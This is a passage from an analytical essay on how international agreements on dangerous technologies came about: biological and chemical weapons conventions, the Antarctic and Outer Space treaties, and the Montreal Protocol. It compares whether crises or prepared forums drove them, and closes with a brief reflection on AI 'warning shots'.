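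It took 13 years to settle what had happened at Sverdlovsk, whereas Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl within two days. The leaked anthrax killed only Soviet citizens and animals, and no foreign instrument could have detected it. The leak therefore gave other governments reason for suspicion but did not create a common emergency. In September 1986 the BWC's members agreed, as a confidence-building measure, to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many members have never taken part.

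The Soviet leadership did not end its biological weapons programme after Sverdlovsk either. Officials moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where scientists developed a deadlier strain. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and revealed much of the programme. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to end it. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, although he had accepted inspections of Soviet missiles.

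Yeltsin promised to close the programme. In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three Defence Ministry laboratories have never admitted foreign inspectors. Zilinskas notes that Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

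### The failure of the verification protocol

The Soviet deception and the discovery of an Iraqi biological programme after the 1991 Gulf War created support for verification. From 1995 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to some of them. It would also have allowed inspectors to investigate suspected violations. By 2001 the chairman had a complete 218-page draft.

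On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the Biological Weapons Protocol and said that no changes could make it acceptable. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that inspection suited chemistry better than biology. Factories that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and have recognisable equipment. States can declare all of them, and an undeclared factory is suspicious in itself. But the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of sites that could do biological weapons work, and the list kept changing.

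Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites and declares 500, and inspectors visit 50 of those in a year. If a secret programme is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, inspectors have a 1 in 200 chance of visiting it that year. The real chance would be lower because a cheating government would keep the site off the list. Mahley also said that visits could expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack.

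Supporters of the protocol thought he was asking too much of routine visits. Visits and investigations together would have made a government less sure that it could hide a programme, even if inspectors rarely found anything. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the draft. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Another obstacle was that some states wanted to use the protocol to dismantle export controls.

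In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The attack didn't revive the protocol, even though governments had a draft text and a review conference due in November. At the conference, the United States called for an end to the negotiating group's mandate, and the magazine Arms Control Today reported that no other country agreed. The attack may have done little for the protocol because it did not look like a violation by another state. The powder resembled the product of the old American programme, and the FBI later blamed a scientist at an American army laboratory. Political opposition to the protocol also predated the attack.

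The BWC's members set up another working group in 2022, and in 2025 it was still discussing verification. That September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details.

### Poison gas and the Geneva Protocol

At The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium and argued that this did not break the promise because cylinders were not projectiles. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million.

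The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still make and stockpile them, and many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised not to use gas first against each other. In a 1938 speech that Zilinskas quotes, the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said that the Soviet Union still adhered to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons if its enemies did. The protocol had no inspectors and no penalties, and the American Senate did not approve it until 1974.

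### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The main powers in Europe had poison gas when the Second World War began or acquired it soon after, but they did not regularly use it in battle there. Germany did use gas to murder Jews and others on a vast scale in its extermination camps. The usual explanation for the restraint in battle is fear of retaliation. Churchill warned in May 1942 that if Germany used gas against Soviet troops, Britain would use it against German cities, and Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany, and they advised that it would bring retaliation without deciding the war.

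The restraint was fragile. In December 1943 German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. The Allies concealed the cause, partly because they feared that Germany might think they were about to use gas and strike first.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. These attacks support the view that the threat of retaliation protected countries able to make it, and that the Geneva Protocol did little to protect other countries.

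The political scientist Richard Price offers a rival account in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain why armies treated gas differently from other terrible weapons, since Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities even though each knew the other could retaliate. Price traces the difference to the promise of 1899, which marked gas as illegitimate before anyone had a useful gas weapon, and to later agreements that repeated this judgement. Political leaders therefore saw the first use of gas as a grave step that needed special justification, and many officers disliked the weapon and neglected to prepare for it. That lack of preparation was one reason gas seemed to offer so little advantage.

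The war against Japan partly supports Price's view. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States, and American officers proposed using gas against troops in caves and bunkers. Roosevelt would not approve it. But American commanders also had practical doubts, and Germany could have retaliated against Allied forces elsewhere until May.

The norm against gas and the threat of retaliation explain governments' restraint better together than either does alone. The norm gave both sides a clear rule they could recognise, and the threat of retaliation gave them a reason to follow it. Mutual vulnerability could therefore restrain governments without an organisation to enforce the rule, but it did not protect countries that had no gas weapons.

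### Iraq's attacks and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iran was in that position in the 1980s. Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and later used nerve agents. UN specialists confirmed the use of chemical weapons in March 1984. The Security Council named Iraq as responsible in 1986 but imposed no penalty, because several powerful governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than about Iraq's use of gas. On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians.

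Export controls came first. Investigators had found that Iraq bought much of what it needed for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade. In June 1985 Australia brought 15 governments together in Brussels to coordinate their controls on chemicals and equipment. This informal group, the Australia Group, still meets and now also covers biological materials. It is the clearest case here of governments creating an arrangement in response to an attack.

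A ban on possessing chemical weapons took much longer, mainly because of disagreement over inspections. In the BWC, states had promised to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. But the U.S. State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* records a conversation in which a Japanese official thought only a partial ban was feasible, because the Soviet Union was reluctant to allow on-site inspections. In April 1984 the United States proposed a full ban with short-notice inspections. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory short-notice inspections in 1987, during the same change of policy that produced the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

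Both superpowers had therefore accepted the principle before Halabja. The massacre added urgency, and in January 1989 about 150 states met in Paris to condemn the use of chemical weapons. Chemical companies still needed assurance that inspectors would not expose their secrets, and many of them took part in trial inspections and a conference in Canberra in September 1989. The United States still wanted to keep a small reserve of weapons and the right to retaliate. President Bush gave up both in May 1991, after the Gulf War, in which coalition troops had prepared for Iraqi gas attacks that never came. Negotiators finished the CWC in 1992, states began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

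The end of the Cold War explains the timing of the Chemical Weapons Convention better than Iraq's chemical attacks do, because it removed the superpowers' main reasons for keeping the weapons and refusing inspectors. Iraq's attacks made the danger vivid, but the first came nine years before the text was ready, and the war with Iran had ended in 1988.

### How the OPCW checks compliance

The CWC created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that governments modelled it on the IAEA. The OPCW has 193 member states and a 41-member Executive Council.

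Verification starts with each state's declaration, which must list its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civil plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts those chemicals into three lists, with the strictest rules for chemicals that are most useful in weapons and have few peaceful uses. It also bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, even if the chemical is not listed.

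In routine inspections, OPCW staff compare the declarations with what they find. They monitor the destruction of weapons and visit a selection of civil plants each year.

A challenge inspection is meant to catch what a state has not declared. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what inspectors see inside. As of 2025, no government had requested one. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused, and the request might reveal intelligence sources.

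| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale use in the decade before signature | None | Iraq against Iran and its own Kurds |
| Position of the main powers | United States already disarming, Soviet Union secretly expanding | Both prepared to destroy their stocks |
| Routine inspection | None | Declared weapons sites and civil plants |
| Response to suspicion | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection or an OPCW investigation |
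| Largest known breach | The Soviet programme | Syria's attacks and hidden stocks |

### Compliance with the chemical ban

OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons declared by eight states. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. Japan is still clearing weapons that its army abandoned in China. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

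Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but it hid part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that was identifying those responsible. The OPCW's members voted the next year to let the organisation assign blame itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites. The OPCW said in 2025 that there might be more than 100 such sites to examine.

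Russia's record also shows the limits of counting declared weapons. In March 2018, six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. In 2020 laboratories found a similar agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denied involvement in both cases, but a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's members added Novichok agents to the convention's lists in 2019.

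The war in Ukraine has led to further accusations. In 2024 and 2025 the OPCW found a riot-control agent in samples from the front. The convention forbids using such agents as a method of warfare, but the OPCW did not say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies accused Russia of also using a choking agent that was used in the First World War, which Russia denied.

In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments said that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with a rare toxin, and they reported Russia to the OPCW. Russia rejected the accusation. Both conventions cover toxins, but only the chemical weapons convention has an organisation with its own inspectors and a network of laboratories.

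## Outer space and the ozone layer: agreements before a disaster

States closed Antarctica to armed forces in 1959, agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and agreed in 1987 to cut production of chemicals that destroy ozone. No disaster had forced them to act. Simon Chesterman, in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", although he accepts that governments sometimes act swiftly and cites the ozone agreement as an example. All three agreements followed some kind of warning, so we can use them to examine how much alarm governments need before they act.

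### Antarctica as a model

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In February 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of British surveyors who were landing supplies, but the dispute never came close to war. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none.

Twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme of 1957 and 1958, and they set their claims aside while it lasted. President Eisenhower invited the other eleven to make this arrangement permanent. Diplomats from the twelve countries held about 60 private meetings in Washington before the formal conference, and the Antarctic Treaty was signed on 1 December 1959.

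The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It also bans nuclear explosions, a ban that southern countries had asked for because they feared fallout. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim to territory. The original parties may send observers to any station at any time, and American observers visited Soviet stations in early 1964. The Soviet Union agreed to these inspections while it was telling the test-ban negotiators that inspectors would be spies. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection explains the difference, because inspectors could learn few military secrets at a research station.

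### Starfish Prime and bombs in orbit

Eisenhower proposed in September 1960 that states apply the Antarctic Treaty's principles to outer space. States had not yet done so when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, code-named Starfish Prime, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific on 9 July 1962. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, nearly 1,500 kilometres away. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in an artificial radiation belt, which damaged the solar cells and electronics of satellites that passed through it. At least six satellites failed within months, including Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite. Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the day after the test, broke down in November after high-altitude Soviet explosions had added to the radiation.

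The Starfish Prime nuclear test damaged satellites belonging to the United States and an ally, a clear example of a shared hazard. But governments had discussed banning nuclear tests in space before Starfish Prime, and the 1963 test ban treaty banned them. The treaty did not stop a country from keeping a bomb in orbit for use in a war.

Fear of orbiting bombs began in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1961 Khrushchev boasted that the rockets that carried his cosmonauts could carry other loads to any place on Earth. Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, said in September 1962 that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Both governments had included a ban on such weapons in orbit in their plans for general disarmament, but the Soviet Union would not agree to a separate ban while the United States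 kept missile bases abroad.

Moscow dropped that condition as relations improved after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban. On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states not to place nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the moon. The resolution was not binding and did not provide for inspections, but American officials thought their tracking stations could detect a violation.

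The Outer Space Treaty, which states began signing in January 1967, made the ban binding. It also reserves the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases and weapons tests there, much as the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica. Parties may visit each other's stations on these bodies after giving notice, but they have no right to inspect a satellite before launch. The treaty does not ban military satellites, conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that pass through space.

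### Did the ban cost anything?

Orbiting bombs had few advantages over missiles. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. Because the Earth rotates in that time, each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres west of the last, and a single bomb comes near a given city only about twice a day. A missile on the ground could reach the same city in about half an hour at any time, and its owner could guard and repair it.

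Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, finds that bans on weapons in new places have worked only where the rule was clear and the weapons had little military use, as on the moon and in Antarctica. He attributes the failure of attempts to regulate submarine and air warfare mainly to complicated rules. His book is excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

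Soviet behaviour supports his point about military use. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty took effect, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit. It could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara said it did not violate the treaty. The Soviet Union deployed it from 1969 until 1983. The ban on orbiting bombs held, but Moscow still built a weapon similar to an orbiting bomb when it saw an advantage.

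A banned weapon can also become more useful. More than 10,000 working satellites are now in orbit, and the American armed forces depend heavily on them. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, and in April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban. If the accusation is correct, the damage to satellites that made Starfish Prime an embarrassment in 1962 is now a reason to want such a weapon, at least for a country that would lose less than its rival.

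### From a hypothesis to the Vienna Convention

Unlike orbiting bombs, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful and already in wide use. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they are stable, nonflammable and not poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that this stability was a danger. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it up to a free oxygen atom. By repeating this process, one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

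Nobody had measured the predicted damage. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of readings showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. According to the models of the time, existing emissions would not cause a global loss for at least another twenty years.

Some governments acted anyway. In 1977 the US Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm health through its effect on the stratosphere. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. Aerosols were an easy place to start because companies could use other propellants or pumps. The European Community agreed in 1980 to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent.

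These national measures made an international agreement harder in one respect, because each side proposed what it had already done. The countries with aerosol bans wanted everyone to adopt one, while the European Community preferred a limit on production capacity, which would have affected it little because its factories had spare capacity.

Governments still disagreed about limiting CFCs when they met in Vienna in March 1985, so they adopted a framework convention without limits. The Vienna Convention committed its parties to cooperate on research, exchange information and meet regularly, and it set out how they could add binding protocols later. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that the absence of controls disappointed many people. But governments that disagreed about CFCs could still join and work from the same data. Some proposals for an AI treaty now follow the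 same design, with a framework convention first and binding protocols later.

The conference passed a separate resolution, introduced at the last moment by the United States and its allies, that authorised the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol by 1987. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, reports that European industry opposed the resolution and that many governments were "at best unenthusiastic". It passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and pressure from UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba.

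### How much did the ozone hole matter?

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower in early spring than in the 1960s. Governments had therefore set the 1987 target before they knew about the ozone hole. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that leaders "sprang into action" after the discovery, but adds that the Vienna resolution made this possible.

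The models had not predicted the hole, and scientists had not settled its cause when the protocol talks began in December 1986. Benedick says most of them considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. He describes the protocol as preventive action based on theory, not a response to harm. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, finds that the records of the talks and the scientific advice to them are consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the hole. The negotiators had a tactical reason to leave it out, because a treaty that relied on the hole could have collapsed if the cause had proved natural.

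Other evidence suggests that the ozone hole still influenced the negotiations. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated several of the protocol's main articles for the United States, calls its discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an interview published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) traces how NASA's coloured maps of the hole spread through newspapers and television from late 1985. One delegate remembered the NASA scientist Robert Watson showing such pictures at the Montreal talks. The delegate compared them to evidence that a jury has already heard when the judge tells it to disregard it.

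These accounts are compatible, since officials can worry about something they leave out of their formal case. The ozone hole cannot explain why governments decided to negotiate a protocol, or the year they chose. It may well have helped persuade them to accept deep cuts, particularly in Europe, where several governments had resisted. But its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. About 150 scientists had produced a joint assessment of the ozone layer, which made it harder for each government to rely on its own experts. American companies also faced possible regulation at home whatever other countries did.

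Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had proved what caused the hole. Scientists were still flying through it at the time. About two weeks after the signing, they announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine there, and in March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible.

### The bargain at Montreal

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and to half of that level from 1998. They also had to freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The protocol could take effect only when at least eleven parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to make the cuts while most of its competitors stayed out.

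The negotiators argued for months over whether to limit production or consumption, which they defined as production plus imports minus exports. Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output, by Reinstein's account. If Europe makes 100 units, uses 60 and exports 40, a rule that only halves production lets it keep all 50 remaining units at home, so its own consumers lose 10 units and foreign buyers lose 40. If Europe must halve both production and consumption, it makes 50, uses 30 and has 20 to export. Reinstein and a European colleague worked out the compromise of limiting both over dinner and beer. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to.

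Trade rules removed much of the advantage of staying outside the agreement. Parties had to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that neither joined nor met equivalent standards. They would also list products containing the chemicals and restrict trade in those. Reinstein had countries such as South Korea in mind, because a company that still used cheap CFCs could have undercut refrigerator makers in countries that had given them up. He says governments never had to impose the restrictions, because everybody joined in the end.

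Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick it was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply. China and India still stayed out until governments agreed in London in 1990 that industrial countries would pay into a new fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

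### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, but it opposed regulation and, after 1980, cut back its search for substitutes. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, as did an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs.

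Grevsmühl and Briday dispute the common explanation that DuPont already had profitable substitutes. They say that the industry's replacements were not ready in the mid-1980s and that the largest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months before Montreal. But Benedick dates the American industry's acceptance of controls to September 1986. Both accounts can be largely right, because the limit on growth that the companies supported in September 1986 was much weaker than the cuts in the final text.

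DuPont had reasons to expect that it could profit from regulation. It was ahead of its European rivals in research, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Substitutes would cost more to make, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. Reinstein thought the dispute between the United States and the European Community was partly a contest between companies that could move into the new market and those, such as Britain's ICI, that could not.

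Scientific evidence seems to have caused DuPont's final change of position. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The international panel published its findings on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

### Why slow harm is different

Ozone loss came from millions of refrigerators and spray cans, and its victims would be people who developed skin cancer decades later. A reactor accident, by contrast, happens at a known time and place, and other governments can usually tell whose reactor it was. This difference makes it harder to rouse the public about ozone loss, but it also means that no single government has an accident to hide.

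Delay is harmful because the chemicals break down so slowly. Suppose the atmosphere holds 3,000 units of a CFC, and each year 1 per cent of the stock breaks down while emissions add 100 units. The stock grows by 70 units in the first year. If emissions fall by half, it still grows by 20. If they stop completely, it falls by 30 in the first year and takes about 40 years to reach 2,000.

The actual situation in 1988 was similar. Benedick reports that the atmosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, and that the hole would close only if this fell to two. Halving emissions was therefore not enough. The danger had also been easy to miss, because ozone over Antarctica collapsed suddenly, after chlorine there had more than tripled from its natural level.

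But the slow pace gave governments time to correct a weak first agreement. The protocol required expert panels to review the evidence regularly. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the limits for everyone without further ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

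By 2018 the protocol had ended 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). That year scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, but independent scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the air.

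### What made early action possible

| | Antarctica, 1959 | Outer space, 1967 | Ozone layer, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | Minor clashes over territory | Sputnik, Starfish Prime and the Cuban missile crisis | A theory and an unexplained ozone hole |
| Countries that mattered most | Twelve with research stations | Two with large rockets | A few industrial producers |
| Cost of restraint | Low | Low | High by early estimates, lower in practice |
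| Substitutes | None needed | Missiles on land and at sea | Ready for most aerosols, in development for other uses |
| Shared exposure | Limited, mainly to fallout | Damage to any country's satellites | Worldwide, greatest near the poles |
| Revision | Amendments need unanimity | Amendments bind only states that accept them | Regular reviews, with tighter limits by majority vote |

The Antarctic Treaty is the clearest case of states acting without first being frightened, since no crisis came before it. But it is weak evidence about dangerous technologies, because nobody had to give up a weapon or an industry. The Outer Space Treaty required almost as little sacrifice, and it followed several alarms. The ozone case is a harder test because governments decided to seek binding limits on a valuable product while the harm was still theoretical, although they made the limits strict enough only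 after scientists had proved the harm.

Shared exposure helped in the ozone case, but the United States had sufficient reason to act without it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the Montreal Protocol's cuts would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had complied. A state in that position does better by restraining itself whatever its rivals do, so it has a stronger motive than either kind of mutual vulnerability in the earlier payoff table provides.

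Sunstein finds the opposite for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. By its own estimates, the United States would have lost by complying even if every other party had complied. Governments had copied the ozone method closely, with a framework convention in 1992, regular scientific assessments and a protocol five years later. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

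## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The ozone method achieved much less for climate change, so a method's success may depend a lot on the circumstances of the case. Comparing the cases shows which circumstances recur. The table gives the number of calendar months from each shock to the signing or adoption of an agreement, and includes three entries where no binding agreement followed.

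| Case and shock | Did both sides know? | Who was exposed | Forum and draft beforehand | Months to agreement | How parties check | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy: Hiroshima, 1945 | Yes | Mainly the Soviet Union at first | Neither | 134 (IAEA Statute) | Inspectors, for limited projects | Lasted and grew |
| Hotline: Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Both superpowers | Both | 8 | Nothing to check | Upgraded in 1971 and 1984 |
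| Test ban: Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Both superpowers, and everyone to fallout | Both | 10 | Own instruments | In force |
| Non-proliferation: China's test, 1964 | Yes | All states, unequally | Forum and agreed principles | 45 | IAEA safeguards | Permanent since 1995 |
| Missile limits, 1972: no sudden shock | – | Both superpowers | Talks from 1969 | – | Satellites | ABM Treaty ended in 2002 |
| Incidents at sea: *Walker* collisions, 1967 | Yes | Both navies | Neither | 60 | Crews' own observation | Still under annual review in 2018 |
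| False alarms, 1979–83 | Only of the American ones | Both superpowers | No draft | No direct agreement | – | National repairs |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Local residents | Forum and model texts | No binding agreement | – | Voluntary guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, after two days | Much of Europe | Both | 5 | Own instruments | In force, seldom tested |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Mainly Japan | Forum only | No binding agreement | – | Action plan and declaration |
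| Biological weapons, 1972: no recent disaster | – | All states | Forum and British draft | – | None | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical weapons: Iraq's attacks, confirmed in 1984 | Yes | States without gas of their own | Forum only | 106 | Inspectors | In force, with breaches |
| Antarctica, 1959: no crisis | – | Few states | Private talks | – | Observers | In force |
| Outer space: Starfish Prime, 1962 | Yes | Owners of satellites | Forum and proposals | 54 | Tracking stations | In force |
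| Ozone layer: the Antarctic hole, 1985 | Yes | Everyone | Forum and mandate | 28 | National reports and air measurements | Tightened repeatedly |

Some of these figures depend on where the count starts. The agreement on incidents at sea came 60 months after the *Walker* collisions but only 18 months after the *Ark Royal* collision. The chemical weapons ban came 106 months after the UN first confirmed Iraqi attacks but 58 months after Halabja. Differences of a few months between cases are therefore not meaningful, but the large differences remain whichever starting point is used.

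### Testing the first two claims

States can agree to restraint without a sudden shock to frighten them, as they did with the Antarctic Treaty, the missile limits of 1972 and the Biological Weapons Convention. But they gave up little in all three cases, so a shock could still be necessary when restraint requires them to give up more. The ozone case is evidence against this, because governments had set themselves a deadline for binding limits before they knew of the ozone hole.

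The claim that a shock is sufficient is even harder to defend. Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to no binding agreement, and the first negotiation after Hiroshima failed. The cases better support a weaker claim, that a shock leads to agreement if a proposal and a forum are ready. The hotline, the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions had both, and governments concluded each within a year of the shock. In the two cases with neither, agreement took at least five years.

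However, the fast agreements also required little of the governments that signed them. The more demanding Convention on Nuclear Safety came 98 months after the Chernobyl accident. Governments may have agreed quickly as much because they had little to do as because the agreements had been prepared in advance, and there are too few cases to separate the two explanations. Preparation also doesn't guarantee an agreement, as the failure of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 shows.

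### Does major change require a crisis?

Chesterman states the crisis view most strongly, writing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". His best examples are the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, and the United Nations, which followed the Second. Many scholars of international relations would agree with him about institutions on that scale. Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, summarises the political scientist John Ikenberry's argument that a great war lets the victors set up a new order, which can last for decades until another great war breaks it. A shock of that size clears away old arrangements that would otherwise keep themselves going.

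If Chesterman means only institutions on the scale of the UN, the Antarctic Treaty is too small to be a counterexample to his claim. But most regimes for dangerous technologies are also small by that standard, so the claim would apply to few of them. It would also be circular if people called a change "major" only when a crisis had come before it.

Chesterman's two examples from weapons technology are weaker than the League and the UN. He traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the agency came too late and with too few powers to fit that account well. He traces the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War, yet he cites Richard Price, who dates its origin to 1899. The war may well have strengthened the taboo without starting it. Chesterman also sees climate change as a warning, since governments have struggled to act on it despite fairly clear scientific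 agreement.

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro is a better counterexample than Antarctica because so many countries took part. Manulak reports that 178 countries sent representatives, including more than 100 heads of state or government. They created a UN commission on sustainable development, and the process also produced conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. He finds no shock, crisis or ecological threshold that explains the date. The problems had been growing for at least ten years, and the solutions had been prominent for at least five. Governments met in 1992 mainly because it was the twentieth anniversary of the UN's first environmental conference, in Stockholm. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two two-year periods, one in the early 1970s and the other in the early 1990s.

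Manulak explains this as a problem of coordination. Reforming an institution takes a lot of diplomatic work, which a government does not want to waste on talks that others ignore. Suppose ten governments would all support a reform, but it will succeed only if they all work on it in the same year. If each picks one of the next five years at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is about 1 in 2 million. Real governments talk to each other, so their odds are far better, but they still need a reason to choose one year over another. An anniversary or a crisis gives them one, and Manulak argues that this is often what gives crises their power.

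If he is right, governments could use a deadline to do part of what a shock does. The ozone negotiators did something similar when they resolved in 1985 to aim for a protocol by 1987, and they met that date. But a date can only bring together governments that are willing to act, and an anniversary probably does less than a disaster to make an unwilling government accept the expense of acting. The climate convention that came out of Rio did not get the United States to accept Kyoto's limits. Manulak also recalls that Canada tried for decades to get the United States to focus on acid rain, a slowly worsening problem.

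### What else has to be in place

In debates about AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that makes a much larger future danger believable. Some people who have studied past warning shots expect one to lead to an international agreement only if a suitable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests are aligned, and a workable solution is ready.

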